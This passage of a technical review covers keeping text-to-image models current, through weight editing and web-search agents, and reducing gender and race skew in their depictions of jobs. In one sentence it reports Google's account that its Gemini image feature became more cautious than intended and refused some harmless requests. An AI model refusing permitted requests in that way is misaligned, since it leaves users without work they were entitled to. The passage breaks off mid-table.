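Justin Trudeau was prime minister of Canada when Arad and colleagues published RoAD, and Mark Carney replaced him in March 2025. RoAD's edit changes the prime minister to Beyoncé, and it can't become outdated because she never held the office. False targets like this suit a benchmark because they stay usable when the office changes hands and the training data can't already contain the answer. But they don't show whether a method can make the update that a Canadian user now needs. Carney led the Bank of England until 2020, so the training data probably include photographs of him,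 but a developer would first have to check whether the model can draw him by name.

Specificity tests can go out of date too. To show that their edit of the US president affected nothing else, Xiong and colleagues generated pictures of the prime minister of Canada and the president of Mexico, which stayed much the same. That was the right result in 2024, but both offices have since changed hands (Claudia Sheinbaum became president of Mexico in October 2024), so a method that left those pictures unchanged would now preserve two outdated facts.

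A single event can also require several edits. When Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022, Britain got a new monarch and a new Prince of Wales. Xiong and colleagues updated "Current Monarch of the United Kingdom" and "Current Prince of Wales" as separate concepts. None of these methods identifies which other facts a change affects, so somebody has to list every affected role.

Keeping a model current therefore means editing it repeatedly, which brings back the problem of accumulated side effects. It would be safer to keep the original weights and a dated list of edits, and to reapply the whole list to those weights whenever an entry changes. EMCID would suit this because developers could store the value found for each concept and repeat only the quick second stage. Xiong and colleagues also urge anyone who releases a model edited with EMCID to state exactly which concepts they changed,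 since the same method can insert disinformation. The list would also help later users find edits that are out of date.

### When the text changes but the picture does not

TIME, ReFACT and EMCID date from 2023 and 2024, and the results above are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer generators get their text vectors from a large language model that can also answer questions. Changing a fact once in that language model might correct both its answers and the generator's pictures.

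Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this on three unified multimodal models, which handle text and images in one system. In each, a language model processes the prompt and a diffusion transformer draws the picture. Their benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edits. Of these, 964 change an attribute, such as an apple's colour from red to blue, and 2,007 change a relation, such as a person's occupation or a building's location.

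The researchers edited the language model with MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, three methods developed for text. To test the model's text output, they checked whether its most likely next word, or piece of a word, began the new answer. To test the images, they used prompts that revealed neither the old answer nor the new one, and had a vision-language model judge whether each image showed the edited fact.

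Relation edits changed up to 92% of text answers (OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit), but only 13% of that combination's pictures reflected the edit. The highest rate for pictures was 18.5%, from BLIP3o-4B with PMET, which changed 76% of text answers. For each model, the table shows the editing method with the highest success rate for pictures generated directly from the prompt.

| Model and editing method | Text answers changed | Pictures that followed, drawn directly | Pictures that followed, after reasoning |
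|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 11.5% | 17.9% |

For the last column, the edited model writes a short explanation before drawing, which recalls the relevant fact and describes how it should look. The image generator then receives this text together with the original prompt. For instance, after an edit that gave peacocks a floral pattern, Ovis-U1 wrote that the bird's feathers had flowers, leaves and vines, and then drew them. This reasoning step raised the overall score for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. The gain was small for BLIP3o-4B, and when that model was edited with PMET, reasoning made its pictures for relation edits slightly worse.

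Gao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the connection between the language model and the image generator. A text edit only has to change which word is most likely to come next. For a picture to change, the altered vectors also have to reach the image generator in a form that affects what it draws. In Ovis-U1, a fixed matrix compresses each vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 on the way. PMET spread its change almost evenly over the 4,096 numbers, and only about 35% of it, measured by squared length, survived the compression. A random change would keep 37.5%, so the edit was no better aligned than a random one with the part the matrix preserves.

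This compression explains part of the problem in Ovis-U1, but the other two models don't have it, and most of their pictures also failed. In BLIP3o-4B, the edit changed the language model's output far more than in Ovis-U1, yet more than 80% of the pictures did not reflect the edit. Gao and colleagues suggest that these changes did not overcome what the image generator had learned about how things normally look because they were too weak or pointed in the wrong direction.

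Reasoning before drawing helped most in the models where it changed the image generator's input most. Compared with direct drawing, it increased the distance between the edited and unedited inputs by a factor of 8.6 in Ovis-U1, 5.1 in OmniGen2 and 2.1 in BLIP3o-4B. Accuracy with PMET also rose most in Ovis-U1 and least in BLIP3o-4B. This fits the explanation but covers only three models. Extra text also changes the input whatever it describes, so the distances alone can't show that the edited fact made the difference.

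Part of the gap arises before the model starts drawing. The text test used the exact wording of the edit, while the picture test used new wording. When the researchers tested the attribute edits with a question set in a realistic scene instead of a direct one, text efficacy fell by roughly 70%. After editing with PMET, Ovis-U1 gave the new answer for 72% of the edits but mentioned it in only 54% of its written explanations, and 28% of the pictures then showed it. Many edits had therefore tied the new fact to one phrase, the same weakness that CAKE exposed in older models.

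UniKE does not directly test outdated office-holders, because Gao and colleagues removed entries whose subject was a generic position. The closest category is occupation, which was the easiest relation to show in an image after reasoning, since a uniform or a tool is often enough. Showing a new president, however, requires a particular face, which the image generator must already be able to draw.

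The benchmark also covers only editing methods designed to change text answers. ReFACT and EMCID instead adjust the text encoder until its output resembles what the image generator would receive for the correct name. Gao and colleagues call for methods that target the connection between text and image generation in unified models, but did not test one.

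## Can the model look up what it does not know?

Weight edits and rewritten prompts can only direct an image model to something it can already draw. Search-grounded generation can supply what is missing. Before the image model starts, an agent (a language model that can use tools such as a search engine) collects text and pictures from the web. It then rewrites the prompt and passes it on with the best pictures as references. Li and colleagues summarise the process in two equations:

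$$(\hat p,\ I_{\text{ref}}) = \pi(p;\,W), \qquad I_{\text{gen}} = G(\hat p,\ I_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $W$ is the web at that moment, $\pi$ is the agent, $\hat p$ is the rewritten prompt, $I_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference pictures and $G$ is the image model, whose weights stay the same.

Whether to search for text or pictures depends on what the model is missing. For "the chancellor of Germany", a text search can find the name Friedrich Merz, which is enough if the image model can draw him by name. For a redesigned bottle, the model needs a description or, better, a photograph. It usually also needs a photograph to draw something that first appeared last week.

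### Three systems from October 2025 to July 2026

*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) runs an existing image model, OmniGen2, in a loop. OmniGen2 draws a picture, and a language model scores how well it matches the prompt. An agent then rewrites the prompt, fetches reference pictures or does both, and OmniGen2 draws again. By default, the loop runs twice.

They tested it on 100 prompts about memes, news, pop culture, celebrities and niche topics, with a language model as judge. OmniGen2 alone scored 75.5 out of 100 for accuracy. Rewriting the prompt raised this to 76.4, reference pictures to 79.7, and the two together to 86.8.

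However, the judge seems to have been lenient. SDXL, which came out in 2023 and had no search, scored 81.5 on the prompts about current news and events. The full system also gained about 6 points on ordinary prompts from two older collections, so perhaps half of its 11-point gain came from the extra attempts and better wording rather than new knowledge.

In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look up information for an image model. They started with a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it to imitate successful searches by Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it by trial and error, basing half the reward on the information it collected and half on the finished picture. A reward based only on the picture would have been unreliable, because the image model sometimes failed even when the agent had found the right information.

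The KnowGen benchmark has 630 prompts that need outside knowledge. Its K-Score weights the correctness of visual details and of any text in the picture at 40% each, and general faithfulness to the prompt and appearance at 10% each. GPT-4.1 assigns the scores.

| Image model | K-Score alone | K-Score with Gen-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.0 | 47.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.4 | 53.3 |

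An untrained agent following written instructions raised Qwen-Image's score only to 22.9, so training accounts for about half the gain. Nano Banana Pro improved in visual details but not in text. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because it already searched for text but not for pictures. KnowGen may favour Nano Banana Pro because that model generated the reference images used for scoring, although people checked the samples.

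*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, July 2026) measured the effect of unnecessary searches. It compared no search, a search for every possible gap in the model's knowledge, and a selective search by Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the scores for Qwen-Image-2, out of 100.

| What the prompt needs | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
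| Mainly pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Mainly written facts | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Searching for every gap lowered scores by about 10 points on prompts where the model needed no help and raised them by 8 or 9 points on prompts where it did. On these figures, a product that always searches would improve its average score only if more than half of its users' prompts needed outside knowledge.

Unneeded searches did harm in two ways. Sometimes a reference replaced something the model already drew correctly, and sometimes the model copied too much from the reference, such as its background or layout.

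The results for selective search look better than they should, because that system drew each picture with and without search and kept the one Gemini 3 Flash picked. The 10-point loss may also be somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose the prompts in the top row on the basis that image models did well on them. A second attempt at such prompts would probably score a little lower even without search.

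### Recognising that a search is needed

An image model produces a picture even when it lacks knowledge of the subject, so the agent has to judge when to search. In the system by Wang and colleagues, the agent lists the knowledge the image model may lack and rates the severity of each gap. It searches only for gaps it rates critical or important, and makes at most three queries.

The right decision depends on the image model. Wang and colleagues treat a piece of knowledge $k$ as something the model has absorbed if searching for it improves the picture by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

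$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(G,p,\text{search}(k)) - Q(G,p,\varnothing)\,\right] < \varepsilon$$

$Q$ is the quality of the picture, and the average covers all prompts that need $k$. Training can move knowledge across this boundary. A flag or a cartoon character looks much the same every year, so the image model can learn it once. News and rare subjects are better left to search. Of the 31,537 people, objects and other visual subjects in the prompts studied, 93% appeared in only one.

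They therefore trained the image model first and then retrained the agent to suit it. With a small version of FLUX.2, the score on prompts that need outside knowledge rose from 26.4 to 29.2 after the first step and to 31.8 after the second. The retrained agent scored only 26.8 with the original image model, which supports the idea that an agent has to match its image model.

The evidence that the agent learned when not to search is weaker. On prompts that need no outside knowledge, the trained image model scored 49.9 alone, 54.0 with the original agent and 56.9 with the retrained agent. Even the original agent, which searched less selectively, improved the score, which conflicts with the earlier finding that indiscriminate search does harm. Both agents also rewrite prompts, which may explain much of the gain.

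Outdated facts make it even harder for an agent to judge whether to search. Given the prompt "the president of the United States", an agent trained before an inauguration may not search because it already has an answer from its training data. These benchmarks mostly contain prompts about unfamiliar or recent things, where the need for a search is easier to recognise. A developer could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by requiring a text search whenever a prompt names a political office without a date.

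### Which commercial generators search the web?

Google's image models can search, but developers using them have to turn the feature on. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the ordinary search tool does not pass the pictures it finds to the image model. Image search is a separate option, which the page demonstrates with Nano Banana 2. A later version of the page recommends a successor, Nano Banana 2.1, which can also use Google Search.

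Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* promotes image search as a source of "real-life references". The Decoder reported that image search was at first available only to developers, not in the Gemini app.

Google's image search also "can't be used to search for people", which seriously limits its use for updating office-holders. If the model was not trained on images of the new president, the developer has to upload a photograph.

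Whether OpenAI's image products can search the web depends on the user's subscription and on how developers connect to them. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, web search came with the paid "thinking" mode, which was open to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026), OpenAI promises more accurate real-world content but does not mention web search.

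Developers can use OpenAI's image models through the Image API or the Responses API. OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends the Image API for making a single picture from one prompt. In the Responses API, a language model can call the image generator as a tool. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists web search as another tool in that API, so a developer can let the language model search before it requests a picture.

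GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.1 points lower on prompts that need outside knowledge than on those that don't, which Wang and colleagues attribute to live search behind its API. OpenAI's documentation casts some doubt on this explanation because it presents search as a separate tool. The model's December 2025 cutoff may explain part of the result, since one of Wang and colleagues' examples of recent knowledge is the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo.

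### Savanna, a test built from July's news

Li and colleagues published the hardest of these tests, Savanna, in October 2026. It concerns things that had been public for only a few days, such as a new football shirt or a redesigned package. They built its 500 prompts in four steps:

1. They searched the news for each day of July 2026 with 50 general queries, such as "team kit design unveiling", covering entertainment, sports, fashion, products and culture.
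2. Language and vision-language models chose a target from each story. Of the final targets, 399 came from the text and 101 were objects visible in the photographs but not mentioned in the text.
3. They ran an image search for each target, limited to results published no more than three days after the story. They kept the target only if at least half of the results showed something else.
4. A vision-language model placed the target in a new scene and wrote a prompt that did not describe its appearance. Three annotators then checked that every prompt had one correct answer.

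The third step uses a measure called retrieval confusion:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{retrieved pictures that show the target}}{\text{all retrieved pictures}}$$

One story concerned the outfit that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup. Six of the eight pictures showed her T-shirt correctly, a confusion of 0.25, so it was dropped as too easy. Her face-shaped bag was kept because only two pictures were correct, a confusion of 0.75.

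Savanna has two scores. The search score is the percentage of prompts for which the agent finds a usable picture of the right target. The generation score rates the finished image:

$$100\,(0.8\,s_{\text{id}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{ctx}})$$

Here $s_{\text{id}}$ is 1 if the target matches the reference, 0.2 if it matches partly and 0 if it is wrong. The term $s_{\text{ctx}}$ is the share of the other requirements, such as the setting, that the image meets. An image that meets all the other requirements but shows the wrong target therefore scores 20.

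The commercial generators did little better, even though Li and colleagues had switched on the models' web search. GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4, Nano Banana Pro 26.1 and Nano Banana 2 34.9. If their images met all the other requirements, these scores imply that GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro averaged only 0.08 out of 1 for the target itself, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.19.

Separate search agents did better. The table shows their scores when they passed references to two different image models.

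| Agent | Search score | Generation, Qwen-Image-Edit | Generation, Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, using GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 37.3 | 47.6 |
| GenClaw, using Claude Opus 5 | about 50 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Gen-Searcher | 43.5 | 37.9 | 47.3 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2 | 46.8 | 58.9 |

Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Ranger-8B on 15,119 successful searches by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nano Banana Pro scored more than twice as high with Ranger-8B's references as with its own search. Much of its weakness on new subjects evidently came from a lack of good references rather than an inability to draw those subjects.

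Ranger had an advantage on Savanna because its training prompts were made from January to June news by the same process as the test prompts. When both used the same image model, Ranger beat Gen-Searcher by 8.9 points on Savanna but only 1.4 on KnowGen. Savanna also leaves out anything easy to find, so typical requests for new things should succeed more often than those in the test.

### Finding the right bottle

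Suppose a user wants a picture of the redesigned zero-sugar drink, in its 2026 bottle, on a picnic table. Searching for images immediately would return bottles from several years. Ranger instead follows three steps, which Li and colleagues call Locate, Corroborate and Isolate.

**Locate.** The agent reads text before it searches for images. The manufacturer's announcement describes a black cap and an updated label, so the agent can add these details to its image search and use them to check the results. Across Savanna, the first image search found a correct picture among its top four results for 71.7% of prompts, compared with 66.0% when GPT-5.1 wrote the search directly from the prompt and 54.4% for the untrained model on which Ranger is based.

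In the corroboration step, the agent compares each picture, its title and its source page with the announcement, and rejects bottles that don't fit. It then checks whether the remaining pictures show the same design. If they don't, it goes back to the text for more details.

The best photograph shows the bottle in a line-up with cans and glass bottles. An image model might copy those too, so the agent crops the picture to the bottle before passing it on. In 102 cases where Ranger cropped a reference, cropping raised the score for the target by 6.3 points with Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.8 points with Nano Banana Pro.

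### What can still go wrong

Similar-looking references remain the biggest problem. On the Savanna prompts with the most confusing search results, Ranger found the right reference 56.4% of the time, compared with about 40% for the agents using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A wrong reference can also produce a convincing mistake. For example, an image based on a photograph of last season's football shirt will accurately reproduce the old design.

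An image search can fail because the web has too few pictures of something new. Li and colleagues followed 50 new things for a week after their announcement, repeating the same image searches. The top eight results included a correct picture for 68% of them within 24 hours, 76% on the third day and still only 80% on the seventh. The sample is small, and the rise is about six more successes out of 50.

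All four studies rely on automated judges, some more trustworthy than others. Savanna's judge compares each image with a verified photograph, so its assessment doesn't depend on the judge's stored knowledge. In a check on 100 images, it agreed with people on 98% of the decisions about references and targets, and on 94.5% of those about the rest of the scene. Wang and colleagues have a weaker safeguard because they trained their image model on scores from the same procedure they later used to test it, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases.

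Search also takes time and money. Ranger can use its tools up to eight times for one picture, and World-to-Image usually generates several pictures to deliver one. Training an agent adds to the expense, and Feng and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for about a day to do it. None of this expense is necessary when the image model can already depict the subject accurately.

A downloaded image model cannot search by itself. Ranger-8B and Gen-Searcher are free to download, so a user could run either agent with an open image model. But the agent would still need an internet connection and a search service, and the image model would have to accept reference pictures. Son and colleagues chose OmniGen2 over SDXL because it accepts them, although SDXL did slightly better on general prompts. For offline use, Wang and colleagues released an archive of more than 700,000 web pages and pictures,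 but it will go out of date just as a model's training data does.

### Search and the default engineer

None of these four studies tested whether search changes occupational skew. Their prompts mostly call for particular things, people or facts, and their scores do not measure who appears when a prompt names only a job.

Search could increase or reduce the skew. A picture search for "engineer" might return mostly men, and a single reference could make every image in a set resemble the same man. A text search might instead find workforce statistics, which an agent could use to vary the people it describes. But an agent that detects no gap in its knowledge will not search, and the prompt "a photo of an engineer" is unlikely to trigger a search. Researchers could measure the effect by generating 100 pictures for each of several jobs with search on and another 100 with it off, then comparing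 the shares of women.

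## Can the stereotypes be corrected without creating new errors?

Correcting a stereotype means changing how often each kind of person appears across many pictures. Making every CEO a woman would only replace one stereotype with another, whereas an edit that updates the chancellor of Germany works if every picture afterwards shows Friedrich Merz. After the correction, the model should still produce a man when a prompt explicitly asks for "a male CEO", and it shouldn't misrepresent who took part in a real event.

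Most of the methods below aim for equal numbers of men and women, which is only one of the targets researchers have proposed. Three of the main studies use scores that amount to the same thing when there are two groups:

$$\Delta=\frac{|F-50|}{50}$$

Here $F$ is the percentage of a job's pictures that show women. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same perceived gender. A score of 0.67, the starting point in two of the studies, means a split of about five to one.

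### TIME: weakening an edit until the split is even

TIME, the method that redirects a prompt by changing the cross-attention matrices, was one of the first attempts to correct these stereotypes. Orgad and colleagues applied it to 35 jobs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each job, they redirected the plain title towards one that specified the less stereotypical gender, such as "A CEO" towards "A female CEO".

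A full-strength edit would make nearly all the generated CEOs women, so the researchers weakened it by raising $\lambda$, the penalty on changing the matrices. At some intermediate strength, the word falls between the two meanings, and the starting noise determines which gender appears. They searched for the strength that produced equal numbers of men and women for "A photo of a CEO", repeated the search for every job, and tested the results on five other prompts per job, such as "A CEO laughing".

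| Job | Women before | Women after editing that job alone | Women after editing all 35 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4% | 35% | 33% |
| Farmer | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| Lawyer | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| Hairdresser | 72% | 54% | 67% |
| Teacher | 85% | 35% | 25% |
| Housekeeper | 99% | 56% | 83% |
| Average $\Delta$, all 35 jobs | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Separate edits halved the average gender skew. Images of teachers and lawyers ended up leaning towards the less stereotypical gender, though both were closer to an even split than before. An edit strength that works for one prompt evidently doesn't work for every other prompt about the same job.

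Editing all the jobs together removed much less of the skew than editing them one at a time. Orgad and colleagues used a single $\lambda$ for all 35 jobs in this test, and the edits also interfered with each other. For example, making software developers female more often also made CEOs female more often. Jobs with the same stereotypical gender affected each other most.

After the edits, the models still mostly followed explicit requests for a man or a woman. Requests for a female worker produced women 99.7% of the time after edits towards men, compared with 100% before. Requests for a male worker produced men 88.4% of the time after edits towards women, down from 94%. The edit for "physician" also carried over to surgeons and neurologists, but "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women.

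### Unified Concept Editing: protecting what is already correct

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, addressed the interference between jobs. Their method, UCE, changes the same matrices as TIME but replaces the general penalty on change with a list of concepts to protect:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

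$E$ contains the concepts to edit and $P$ the ones to preserve. For a job with the text vector $c$, the target is

$$v^*=W^{\text{old}}(c+\alpha_1a_1+\alpha_2a_2+\dots)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the vectors for words such as "male" and "female", and each $\alpha$ sets how much of that attribute to add. The method finds these amounts by trial and error:

1. Generate pictures for every job on the edit list and have CLIP label them.
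2. If a job's shares are within 5 percentage points of the target, move it to the preserve list.
3. For the remaining jobs, adjust the amounts, edit the matrices and start again.

UCE reduced the average $\Delta$ from 0.67 to 0.22 across 35 jobs, with 250 pictures of each. TIME reached 0.44 in the same comparison, and 0.31 when Gandikota and colleagues gave it a preserve list too, so the list accounts for a large part of the improvement. Sheriffs, who were almost all men at first, came close to an even split (0.10), while doctors remained somewhat further from one (0.20).

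UCE can adjust several ethnic groups at once, but the only evidence is example pictures, because Gandikota and colleagues considered automatic race labels too unreliable for counting the results. They also found that correcting one bias can introduce another. The unedited model showed men in 48% of pictures of "a black person" but in 96% of pictures of "a native american person", so adding Native American doctors could also add men. An extra word in the prompt can have a similar effect. "Person" gave an even split of men and women, but "successful person" gave 88% men.

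UCE also does little for jobs that are not on its list. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test on 50 jobs, in which UCE with its original list of 37 jobs lowered the average only from 0.67 to 0.59. The test jobs included fence erector and gas pumping station operator, which few people would think to list.

### Fair Diffusion: a coin toss for every picture

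TIME and UCE both have to find an edit strength at which random noise happens to produce the desired split. A simpler approach is to choose the gender at random before generating each picture. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, did this without changing any weights. Their software checks whether the prompt contains a job from a lookup table. If it does, the software picks a direction with equal probability: towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. It then adds this direction to the ordinary guidance at the denoising steps:

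$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{\varnothing})+\gamma$$

The first two terms are the usual classifier-free guidance with strength $s$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $p$ is the user's prompt. The new term, $\gamma$, pushes the picture in the chosen direction. To get 70% women, an operator only has to change the odds of the random choice.

Friedrich and colleagues tested 150 jobs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, grouped by whether they leaned towards men or women. After correction, the median for each group was within 4 percentage points of an even split, though some individual jobs stayed outside that range. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct because the model often drew the machine. With the same seed, most of the picture apart from the person stayed the same.

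The table is the main weakness, because the method ignores any job not listed in it. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who runs the model can also leave the table out or set the odds to strengthen a stereotype. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results, and the gender evaluations of TIME, UCE and Shen and colleagues' method covered only men and women.

### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

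Shen and colleagues wanted a correction that also covers unlisted jobs, so they trained on 1,000 job titles and tested on 50 others. Their training objective depends on a batch of pictures, because no single picture can match or miss a target share. For gender, each round works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 pictures for one job, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a man's or a woman's.
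2. An algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match the target. For an even split, the ten least masculine-looking faces get the target "woman" and the ten most masculine-looking get "man". The four in the middle get no target, because the method acts only when it is at least 80% confident of the assignment.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the faces move towards their targets. Other penalties discourage unrealistic faces and unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture.

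The third step was difficult because the exact gradient (the direction in which to change each weight) grows out of control as it passes back through the denoising steps. Shen and colleagues solved this by ignoring each step's influence on the others.

The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The race score is the average difference in share between each pair of the four groups, so 0 means equal shares and 0.5 means everyone belongs to one group.

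| Version | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained on gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Trained on race only | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Training to correct race alone made the gender skew slightly worse, so it is safer to correct race and gender together. The joint correction still reduced the share of people aged about 40 or over from 20% to 15%. Adding a target of 25% for that age group brought its share to 24.8%. The same method could match workforce statistics if a developer preferred those to equal shares.

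The method can also produce pictures that pass the gender classifier although the person still looks like the other gender, as happened with some pictures when Shen and colleagues trained the image network. An audit with only one classifier would count these pictures as successes. The researchers therefore recommend training the text encoder, which gave nearly the same score with less damage to skin texture.

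Some faces and cartoons looked less natural after training, and the model seemed to become worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg. One researcher noticed this in a few pictures, but it matters for outdated facts because a correction that weakens the link between a name and a face could also affect office-holders. The training took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. That is feasible for a developer but much slower than UCE, which computes each edit in less than a minute.

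### Newer methods, often tested on an old model

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 aims to fix the weaknesses of these four approaches. *FairGen* (2025) adjusts the latent during generation to maintain whatever distribution the operator considers fair. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) includes Shen and colleagues' method among its five comparisons. Its test uses 500 pictures per job, which gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points, but it covers just four jobs and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022.

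Results on such an old model may not carry over to current generators, many of which use a language model as the text encoder. Developers often give that language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's words. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) had Gemma 2 write text under the default system prompts of image generators and found that these prompts can lead it to add assumptions about who the person is. The paper's correction, FairPro, targets the system prompt, so it needs no change to the weights.

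Kim and colleagues found that the guidance scale changes the gender split in images of a job, so a correction tuned to give an even split at one scale may not do so at another. Developers should therefore check the correction at every setting users can choose.

Newer tests also check for overcorrection. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) prompts for each of 34 jobs and sports twice, once without a gender and once with the gender the original model drew more often. The second prompt is necessary because many corrected models struggle to draw the group that used to dominate. For example, a model corrected to draw more female doctors may fail when a user asks for a male one.

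*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark that measures both too little variety and overcorrection. Most of the models tested showed too little variety, while many corrections changed attributes that the prompt had specified. The best balance came from methods that first use a language model to interpret the prompt, either to rewrite it or to decide how to apply Fair Diffusion. This makes sense, because a language model can recognise a job that isn't on a preset list and detect when the user has already described the person.

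These studies use different models, occupations and scores, so they don't show which method works best. For current generators, context-aware prompt rewriting looks like the most practical choice because it handles explicit requests better than a fixed rule and doesn't require access to the weights.

### Why asking for diversity can make everyone look alike

Users can try to correct the skew by asking for diversity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that explicitly asked for diversity. The study tested five generators on five roles, with ten pictures for each combination, and people labelled the results. The table shows the share of women with the neutral prompt, then with the diversity prompt.

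| Generator | CEO | Software engineer | Nurse | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% | 70% → 60% | 90% → 71% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 40% → 22% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 10% |

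Some results clearly improved, such as FLUX.1-dev's software engineers. But Grok-2's CEOs went from all men to all women, and three generators still produced no images of male nurses. SDXL Turbo made similarly complete switches in ethnicity, with nurses going from all white to all Black and teachers from all white to all Asian.

With ten pictures, the margin of error can reach about 31 points, so most of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, but a change from 0% to 100% could not. The study covers too few jobs to rank the generators, but it shows that the same kind of instruction can have very different effects.

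The results are probably uniform because diversity describes a group, while each picture usually shows one person. A generator cannot make one CEO diverse, and it has no record of the other nine pictures. It may treat "diverse" as a description of appearance and, for every seed, draw the kind of person whose photographs often carry that word.

Choosing a specific description at random for each picture avoids this problem. As a comparison for TIME, Orgad and colleagues added "male" or "female" at random to prompts for the unedited model. The average $\Delta$ was 0.14, half of TIME's. With 120 pictures per job, chance alone would produce a $\Delta$ of about 0.07, so the model probably didn't always follow the added word. A random word can also contradict the rest of the prompt, for example by turning "a pregnant doctor" into "a male pregnant doctor".

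*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose a target distribution and then writing prompts to match it. This gives control to people who cannot retrain a model. Smith and colleagues object that prompting makes users responsible for fairness and leaves the model's associations unchanged. Both points are reasonable, but someone who needs a varied set of pictures today cannot wait for a developer to retrain the model.

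### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI added its correction for prompts such as "firefighter" to DALL·E 2 in July 2022. The correction applied at the system level, and the announcement included no measurement of how it affected the accuracy of historical scenes. The prompt rewriter in DALL·E 3 could also vary the people shown by adding details about gender and ethnicity.

Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024. Its Gemini app placed people in historical groups they could not have belonged to, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Google paused the generation of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In a company blog post, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for prompts that clearly should not produce one. The model had also become more cautious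 than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan also defended the original aim. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian should get exactly that. The distinction is sound, but Gemini did not apply it reliably. In August 2024, Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users and using a newer image model, Imagen 3.

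OpenAI's March 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator reflect the lesson of this episode, because they checked for both too little variety and unwanted variety. Neither company has published comparable results for its 2026 generators, so users cannot tell from the system cards whether the products still add demographic details to prompts.

Avoiding Gemini's error of 2024 doesn't fix the original skew. In Balestri's audit of January 2026, software labelled none of the people drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as Black. If the product had been adding ethnic descriptions at random, even rarely, some of the pictures should have shown Black people. Google seems either to have stopped applying such a correction to these prompts or to have applied one that had little effect.

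### The "factuality tax"

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a general request for diversity reduces accuracy. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups were present. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

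The researchers then prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the participants' faces, with and without a diversity instruction. They used FairFace to sort the faces into seven racial groups and measured each image's accuracy as the share of those groups it correctly included or left out. For example, if only white people took part in an event but the image shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups are correct and the accuracy is 71%.

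The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. The last column is the average number of groups in the picture minus the number in the historical label.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups |
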